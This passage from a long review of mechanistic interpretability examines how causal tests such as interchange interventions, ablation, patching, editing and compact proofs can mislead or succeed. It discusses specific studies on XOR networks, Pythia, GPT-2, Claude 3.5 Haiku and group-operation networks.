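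The examples in the paper's appendix show that these totals exaggerate the disagreement. In another XOR network, four formulas passed the interchange tests. One amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "neither both nor none". These mean the same thing and use the same neurons, and the remaining two only add a redundant step. The disagreement about location is more substantial, because either of two neurons could carry "at least one".

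Many of the circuit readings also differ very little. For one circuit, four readings agree about every neuron except the last. According to these readings, the two neurons that feed it always have opposite values, so the four disagree only about what would happen if both were 0 or both were 1. This never happens when the network runs normally, but a researcher could set the values by hand and observe the result. So some of the 45,000 explanations are rewordings, and others survived because the consistency test was weak. Even without them, several different circuits and locations would remain.

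### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search may only rotate a layer's activations before it swaps values between runs. The theorem allows any alignment map, meaning any reversible way of rewriting the activations as a new list of numbers, and it makes five assumptions:

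- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- From every layer, the network can still produce every possible output, given suitable activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
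- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the swapped values come from runs on actual inputs.

The proof constructs a suitable map. Since every input has its own activations, the map can assign each input the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and keep the remaining information in the spare neurons. A swap then creates a new combination, such as S from the source and everything else from the base. The map can send this combination to any unused activations from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires, which is 12 in the adding example. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

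The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, non-linear maps on real networks to test whether maps that had been proved to exist could also be found in practice. In one task, a small trained network had to compare two pairs of objects and say whether both pairs matched or both did not. Using rotations, the researchers could find the algorithm's variables in the early layers but much less well in the third, whereas flexible maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. Where the network appeared to keep its variables therefore depended on the choice of map.

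Flexible maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, even though those networks could not do the task. But an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the trained maps were not powerful enough to find the solution that the theorem guarantees.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps could align all of the models with the algorithm, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. The maps aligned the models perfectly when the weights were random. Such a map must be doing the task itself, much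 as a powerful probe can learn the property it is supposed to detect.

Researchers who allow only rotations have to assume that the network stores its variables in a simple form, and there is evidence that some networks do not. If they allow any map, the test no longer rules anything out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Restricting the maps

Restricting the maps makes the results somewhat more informative. In the largest Pythia model, flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate throughout training, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to trust rotations more. Testing on different data also helps, since the flexible map did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

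*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Icard and his co-authors, accepts the theorem and connects it to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if the rules for mapping physical states to steps of a program are loose enough, an ordinary object such as a rock runs every program. Philosophers had hoped that a causal definition of running a program would prevent this. The theorem shows that it does not if the map is unrestricted.

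Icard and his co-authors keep the permissive definition anyway, since the map gives a researcher control over the network's output. But they argue that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain much. People want an explanation to cover inputs they haven't tried and what the network will do after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same algorithm should work for pairs of arrows. An algorithm found through a lookup table gives no reason to expect this, because the table has no entries for arrows. For an explanation, the permissible maps are therefore those that follow the way the system handles new inputs. This standard is sensible, but it makes a successful interchange test only part of the evidence, and it doesn't identify in advance which maps will meet it.

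*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) weakened the reply further by showing that even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. The paper imagines a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Like h3 in the toy network, this neuron has no outgoing weights. Let g be the neuron's value, and let n be a number that makes the model choose a plural verb when n is positive. "The man" gives g = −1 and "the woman" gives g = 1, but both give n = −1, so the model follows both with "is".

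Now use a linear map that rewrites g and n as

u = g, v = n − g.

For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. A researcher replaces u with 1, its value for "the woman", and leaves v at 0. Reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = v + u = 1, so the model now outputs "are". Setting g to 1 directly would not have changed the output, but this result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. The map causes this by tying g, a direction that separates the inputs, to n, a direction that affects the output, when the model itself never connects the two.

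Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever the inputs are well enough separated along one direction and another direction reliably steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they used rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions to make gender appear to control verb number in Pythia-1b. They chose this pairing because no competent model should use it.

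Sutter and colleagues also found a parasite in an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A benchmark had suggested that it keeps a variable for whether to carry a one, as in 27 + 64, but researchers had not found this variable using rotations. With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found a candidate that passed the interchange test. But when they removed its two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. This result alone is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts, but the geometry supported it. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine variable in subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the two directions could be aligned.

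Rotations were considerably worse than the more flexible maps at finding parasites, so restricting the maps provides some protection. The further checks by Sutter and colleagues also exposed the false carry variable. Their results are stronger evidence against relying on interchange accuracy alone than against causal testing in general.

### "Sentiment" in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, run without correcting for the number of comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, it will produce about ten false alarms. The study contributed to a wider reform of statistics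 in neuroscience.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar test on a neural network. They randomized every weight in BERT, so that it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

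The comparison with the salmon is loose. The fish had no information about the photographs, but a random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in good reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this effect. The result shows that a probe's success need not reflect anything the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues propose to test findings against random networks directly. A researcher first measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, for example by a probe's accuracy. She then randomises the weights many times, applies the same method to each random network and counts how many fit at least as well. The p-value is

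p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network outperforms all 20. If one random network matches or outperforms it, the p-value rises to about 0.095.

The test was applied to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the latitude and longitude of places, the random versions kept the trained word representations of a small Pythia model and randomised the rest. The trained model's final layers clearly did better than those of the random versions.

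BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, because the trained model misses the threshold if even one random network matches or beats it, and its advantage grew in the later layers. The test is still a useful addition to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which randomise the labels instead of the network. The test would also have detected the problem with the flexible maps that aligned random Pythia models perfectly, because if all 20 random networks score 100%, no trained network can do better, and p is 1.

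Passing a comparison with randomly weighted networks is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. It suggests that training contributed to a pattern, but not that the network uses the pattern or that only one mechanism fits. A network with random weights may also contain a mechanism. In the study of tiny networks, some random ones computed a logic gate without any training, and these also had several valid explanations.

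### Choosing the variables

All of these tests start after someone has decided what to look for. Some critics argue that this decision comes before causal inference, which can't be used to make or validate it. A causal graph needs variables that someone could in principle change in a definite way. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made this point about whether obesity causes death. People can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, with very different effects on their health, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies the intervention.

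The claim that an attention head makes a model truthful is similarly incomplete, because "truthful" could mean that the model's answers are accurate, that they match what it internally represents as true, or that they indicate when it is unsure. Each meaning calls for a different experiment, and no theorem about causal graphs determines which one to run. Researchers who study models' written reasoning must similarly choose whether to use a word, a sentence or a whole step as the unit of analysis.

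Researchers also choose how to divide the network into parts. *MechRL* (2026) divides GPT-2 Small into 144 attention heads and twelve other layers, with roughly 32,000 connections between them, and calls this level of detail "a modelling choice". A researcher who used single neurons or combinations of them would be searching a different set of circuits. Learning the variables automatically doesn't avoid the problem, because the features found by a sparse autoencoder, for example, depend on the data its designers chose and their preference for using few features at a time.

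The critics' remedy follows David Freedman, who admired Snow for going door to door. They want researchers to define each variable in plain language, use a language model to judge which texts fit the definition, and have people check a sample of the judgements by hand. They also want researchers to publish this procedure with their code, so that others can dispute the definition as well as the calculations.

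The objection is strongest for concepts such as truthfulness and weaker for a carried digit, which has an exact definition. It goes too far if it means that evidence has no bearing on the choice of variable. Snow decided to classify houses by water company before he had counted most of the deaths, and the death rates then showed that the classification mattered. Farr's variable was just as well defined, but it was no use in Newcastle. Such evidence can count against a poor variable, but it cannot identify variables that researchers never considered.

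### When two explanations are the same

There may be fewer competing explanations than were counted, because explanations that look different can be equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none" should count as one explanation.

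Nobody can examine every possible network, so they estimate equivalence by comparing two models. They make a variant of the first model by altering parts that lie outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then check whether the first model's activations resemble the variant's at least as closely as they resemble the second model's, and do the same starting from the second model. If s is the number of times the answer is yes after n rounds of two checks, the score is

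congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models share a mechanism, each check should be like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If each model always resembles its own variant more, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were.

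They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to process such sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

Even explanations that are not equivalent may be harmless rivals. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and accept that someone who only wants prediction and control may not need a unique explanation. Their later paper on the dead salmon therefore makes identifiability depend on the question. Researchers should state which causal questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations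 they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e has the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if only one explanation, or one class of equivalent explanations, has the lowest error.

In the XOR example, both circuits have an error of 0 if the researcher tests only whether each gives the right outputs when it runs alone. If she also tests what each predicts will happen when she sets p or r to 0 in the full network, each circuit's prediction is wrong for one of its own units, and only the account with both pathways has no errors. By the same reasoning, Méloux and colleagues regard the effect of changing a particular component as identifiable, because the researcher can specify the intervention completely, but they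 don't regard the claim that the mechanism is located in that component as identifiable, because other components may do the same job.

Congruity also has this difficulty. To make variants of a pretrained model, researchers must already know which parts lie outside its circuit. In the XOR network, someone who had found p and q would alter r and s, and vice versa.

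## Whether mechanistic accounts can be tested in ways correlational ones cannot

If several mechanisms can pass the same test, it matters which claims the test could have refuted. Correlational claims can fail tests too. Farr published his formula before the deaths of 1854, and a high death rate on the hills would have refuted it. Researchers can test a probe in the same way by training it on some inputs and scoring it on others. They can also check that it outperforms a probe trained on random labels or on an untrained network. Joshi and colleagues give another example, automatically generated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. A description such as "names of cities" is good if it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Such descriptions can score well even for random structure, so they also need controls.

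A correlation implies nothing about what would happen if someone changed the pattern, so no intervention can refute it. Ablating unit h3 in the toy network left the output unchanged, but h3 still predicted the output on ordinary runs. Ablation or patching can refute the claim that a part has a causal effect, even if nobody knows how the part works. A mechanistic account also includes claims about what each part does and how the parts fit together, so it can be wrong in more ways. Each test for these errors can also give misleading results.

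### Ablation, and layers that compensate

Ablation tests whether a network needs a part. Researchers often replace the part's activation with zero or its average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), also lists the activation's value on a different input as a common replacement. If the output gets worse, the network depended on the part, at least on those inputs and with that replacement. Even if the output barely changes, the part often still matters.

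McGrath, Rahtz and their colleagues showed why in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

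Later layers were compensating for the ablated one. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some late blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 points might lower the score by only 3. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

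The XOR network also had a spare pathway, but both of its pathways were always active, whereas here a later layer changed its behaviour after the damage. The compensation grew with the importance of the layer. The relation was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how strongly the rest of the network responded. Ablation's underestimate can therefore be largest for the layers that contribute most. Ablation still detects an effect because the compensation is incomplete, but a researcher who finds a small effect has to check what the later layers did before concluding that the part is unimportant.

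### Patching, and dormant pathways

Patching tests whether a part is enough to change the output in a particular way. Cirillo and colleagues used it on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms. They ran the model on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one block in the first layer with that block's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching the corresponding block in the second or third layer also changed the answer. Each block was therefore enough on this pair of recordings, so the result is not evidence that the model recognises vacuum cleaners in any particular one of them.

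A whole block carries many things at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activations instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network that copies its input x. It has three internal units,

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

Only h3 carries x to the output. Unit h1 has no connection to the output, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were active but is always 0. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching h3 correctly changes the output to 5. Patching the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally gives the same result. The sum h1 + h2 rises from 1 to 5 and the difference h1 − h2 stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is then 2·h2 + h3 = 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction had carried x. The patch used the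 difference in h1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate h2, which normally never varies. The parasite features described earlier are a later and more general version of this problem.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over some milk, and the model must complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to pick the other name. Distributed alignment search found a direction for this signal in the layer 8 block that processes each position separately, although earlier researchers had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. It also found one in the running total to which every layer adds its output.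 Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
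| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened this preference, but patching one direction inside the block removed nearly half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weights' output. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, as one would expect if the model really used it.

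Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard such cases as ordinary results of how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that a search has found nothing if the resulting direction changes only 4% of answers. They point out that a percentage fall in preference can mislead, because a model that moved from 50.5% confidence to 50.25% would lose half of its preference without changing its answer. That is true, but the 46.7% fall in GPT-2's preference was large, reducing its odds for the right name from about 33:1 to roughly 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

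The reply also argues that the check for disconnected parts would wrongly flag h3, the one unit that actually carries x. Removing the disconnected part of h3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this figure depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. Patching normally rescales a direction to length 1, which gives an output of 5. The misleading combination of h1 and h2 also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the toy network shows how the problem arises but cannot show that the check detects it. Evidence for the check has to come from GPT-2.

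The two groups agree about most of the facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the main comparison and found that patching the running total changed 70% of answers, while patching the block changed 4%. The groups disagree about whether finding a variable that works only during the patch counts as a discovery about the network. Such a variable shows what the network could do. But Makelov and colleagues have the better case if the goal is to explain how the network normally reaches its answer, because h2 is always 0 on normal runs.

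### Locating a fact in order to change it

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, they ought to be able to change it there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used this idea to design an editing method called ROME. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Restoring the original activations in one place at a time then shows where the probability recovers. The effects were largest, on average, in early layers, and ROME rewrites weights there.

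Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact predicts where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly. They then used ROME at several layers to replace each fact with a false one. The edits achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, although tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing and successful editing was −0.13, but it should have been strongly positive if tracing predicted where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

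Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods, and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied more in these tests than with ROME, which worked so well that it might have left tracing little to predict. Even so, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing shows where new information can override it. Makelov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that an edit like ROME's is approximately equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work through a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact.

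In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where the evidence for a location looked even better. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a language model, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this edit and also tried it on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked far better, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 1 in 60 million.

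They then replaced the fixed direction with the best edit an optimisation procedure could find for a given set of heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training all the heads' output weights to favour truthful answers. It often worked just as well at the random heads, which had originally failed because the edit was poor. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads, and five matched the full training, though a probe did poorly on all five.

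This result comes from one model and one test of 817 questions, and the chosen heads did keep a small advantage when the model only had to rank given answers. An optimised edit is also powerful enough that, like the flexible maps in the previous section, it may create the behaviour it appears to find. Any successful edit shows that later parts of the network respond to what the researcher inserted, which is enough for controlling the model, but it does not show that the edited heads normally supply it.

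### Predicting a new failure

Ablation, patching and editing all change something inside the network. A researcher who knows a mechanism can also use it to design an ordinary input on which the network should fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They studied how it places line breaks in fixed-width text. The task is difficult because the model receives pieces of words without their character counts.

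According to their account, the model adds up the lengths of the pieces of text since the last line break. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, and the model then compares that space with the length of the next word. If lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42, "tin" fits, since it would bring the line to 46 with a space. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model starts a new one.

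The model's average activations for values of this count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. A linear probe alone would have been misleading, because it explained 98.5% of the count's variation, which suggests that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the position on the curve with the average position for another count, the model broke its lines to match the new count.

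The researchers then tried to disrupt the model's counting. Some of the relevant attention heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but on a wider range of texts they sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a new count might sensibly begin. If the account was right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should divert the heads' attention and upset the count, even when the line stayed the same length. It did, and the model no longer predicted the line break, to which it had given a probability of 0.79.

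Strange characters might disrupt any prediction, so Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 other two-character sequences at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were also associated with code. The more a sequence diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt the line-break prediction. This relation supports the account better than the success of "@@" alone, because it links the failure to the heads that were supposed to cause it.

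A correlational account of line breaks would have given no reason to try "@@", but the researchers found it by watching where the heads attended. The mechanism then explained why it should matter. They predicted that the probability would fall but did not calculate in advance by how much. Someone could also have found the weakness without any theory by trying every pair of characters. A mechanism is most useful when there are too many inputs to try, as there would be with longer ones.

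### How a network adds on a clock

Researchers who can read an algorithm from a network's weights can also work out what the network must do on inputs they have not run. The best-known example is the 2023 study of clock addition by Nanda and colleagues, whose small transformers turned each number into a rotation. For rotations of w degrees per unit, the network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

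cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with w = 30, the sum 9 + 5 gives the answer 2 a score of cos 360° = 1. The nearby answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, only 0.13 less. The networks therefore add up the scores from several speeds of rotation. At a second speed of 150 degrees per unit, the answers 1 and 3 each score −0.87, which brings their totals to 0. The right answer scores 1 again, for a total of 2, and the next-highest total is 1.

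The identities require the network to multiply, for example cos wa by cos wb, but its neurons only add up their inputs and apply a simple non-linear function. The identities alone don't explain how the network does this. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained this step for one type of network. They found that its neurons together approximate the result much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve, and they used this to calculate limits on the network's error. A similar unexplained step led to a disagreement about networks trained on a harder task.

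### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Clock addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 shuffles of five cards form another, and the result of combining two of them can depend on which comes first. A network for this task receives two shuffles in order and has to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the clock algorithm to such networks. On their account, the network represents each shuffle by a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each possible answer by how well reversing that shuffle would cancel the product. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and task and described a different algorithm. They argued that each neuron detects something like whether the combined shuffle moves a particular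 card to a particular position. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of all the shuffles that also don't move that card there.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts correctly described individual neurons in all the networks they examined. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and the account by Stander and colleagues was compatible with many sets of weights, some of which would do the task badly. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account could not be true, the results still appeared to support it. The interventions could have refuted the account, but their results were only weak evidence for it.

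Their own account specifies how the neurons work together. In a version with three cards, three arrows in a plane represent the cards. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, so every shuffle moves them onto one another. The product of an arrow with itself is 1, and the product of two different arrows is −½. The network also assigns each arrow a height, for example −1, 0 and 1 for arrows 1, 2 and 3.

For each possible answer, consider the shuffle that is left over after undoing both inputs. If the answer is right, this leftover shuffle moves nothing. The answer's score is

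score = −Σ (height of i − height of j) × (product of arrow i and the arrow to which the leftover shuffle moves j),

where the sum includes every pair in which i is higher than j. The three height differences are 1, 2 and 1. For the right answer every product is −½, and the score is (1 + 2 + 1)/2 = 2. If the leftover shuffle swaps arrows 1 and 2, one product becomes 1, and the score is −(1 − 1 − ½) = ½. Any shuffle that moves the arrows has to move at least one of them to a higher place, and that costs points, so every wrong answer scores less than the right one.

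This account also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, networks for five cards learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. On this account, the common kind needs only five arrows and the other needs ten. Since each pair of arrows requires its own neuron, a complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the other.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

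Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared the accounts using a test that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced. One can always prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less calculation. A better explanation should guarantee a higher minimum for the same amount of calculation.

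For the shuffling networks, the researchers first build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculate how far the right answer leads in it. They then use the real network's weights to calculate the most its scores could differ from the ideal ones in favour of a wrong answer. If the lead is 5 points and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the difference could be 6, the right answer isn't guaranteed. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead exceeds the largest possible difference. Because the procedure checks the explanation against the weights, the guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it may then be too weak to be useful.

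In the account with arrows, the scores in the idealised network depend only on the leftover shuffle, so checking one pair of inputs is enough to check all 14,400. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove how accurate each one was. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. Using their own explanation, they proved in 0.75 seconds that accuracy was at least 50.4% on average. They could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks using the account by Stander and colleagues.

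The average was 50.4% because the proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation, for instance because neurons for some pairs of arrows were missing. For the 55 networks without these deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The researchers looked for the deviations after seeing which proofs had failed, so this figure is somewhat biased in the explanation's favour, but the deviations are visible in the weights. The failed proofs led the researchers to gaps in an explanation they might otherwise have applied to every network.

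A failed proof is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it. Part of the account by Stander and colleagues was true, yet it yielded no guarantee. Researchers have to translate an explanation into a proof by hand, and a wasteful translation can ruin the result. A good guarantee also does not rule out other explanations that would have done as well. In this case, though, the rival accounts turned out to be partial descriptions of one structure, which is more encouraging than the thousands of explanations for tiny XOR networks would suggest.

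Gross and colleagues had developed the method on an even simpler task. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies whatever it attends to. Even if the other three numbers are all one below the largest, their combined weight is 3 against the largest's 3.4, so the largest still outweighs them. The table compares three of the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried.

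| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| The division of the network into three separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| More detail about how each path works | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needed about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee was less than five percentage points lower. The third needed even fewer calculations, but its guarantee was much lower. Without one of its techniques for limiting errors, the guarantee for the same networks would have been only 34.9%, so the result again depended heavily on the translation.

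Estimating accuracy does not require a compact proof. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would give the accuracy of any of these networks to within two percentage points, with more than 99.9% confidence and no explanation. But it would not show whether an explanation was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compact proof generally needs a causal-mechanistic explanation to guarantee anything useful. A correlational account is therefore less able to pass this test than any of the others.

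### What works on larger models

Researchers already use ablation and patching on models with billions of parameters, but patching needs a separate run for every part they test. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the slope of the output measure:

estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation).

If the measure rises by 2 for each unit of an activation, and the patch would raise that activation by 3, the estimate is 6. Two ordinary runs and one calculation of the slopes give estimates for every part. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the old activation and the new one, so it can be wrong when the network's response is strongly non-linear. In 2026, Cirillo and colleagues still rated the scalability of mechanistic methods as "medium-low" because causal testing has to go through all of a model's components.

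The line-breaking study shows that a detailed mechanism can support new predictions about a commercial language model, but it covered one narrow behaviour and took a great deal of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They succeeded after training a tool related to sparse autoencoders, which gave them 10 million features to search. They still did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

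Compact proofs are much harder to extend. Gross and colleagues and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues both studied networks with a single layer of attention heads or hidden neurons. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is small errors that follow no known pattern. If ten parts of a network each differ from the explanation by 0.1 and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. In a deep network, later layers may also amplify the errors from earlier ones until the proof guarantees nothing. A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what people ask a language model.

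## Which kind of account better predicts behaviour on new inputs

So far, compact proofs work only for tiny networks. For larger models, researchers have to forecast behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from those used to train the model or find the explanation. Two studies of such forecasts seem to contradict each other. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the variables a model uses to reach its answers are the best internal predictors of its mistakes. Li and colleagues found that an attention pattern can predict which rule a model will follow even when the pattern works against that rule.

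### Is this answer right?

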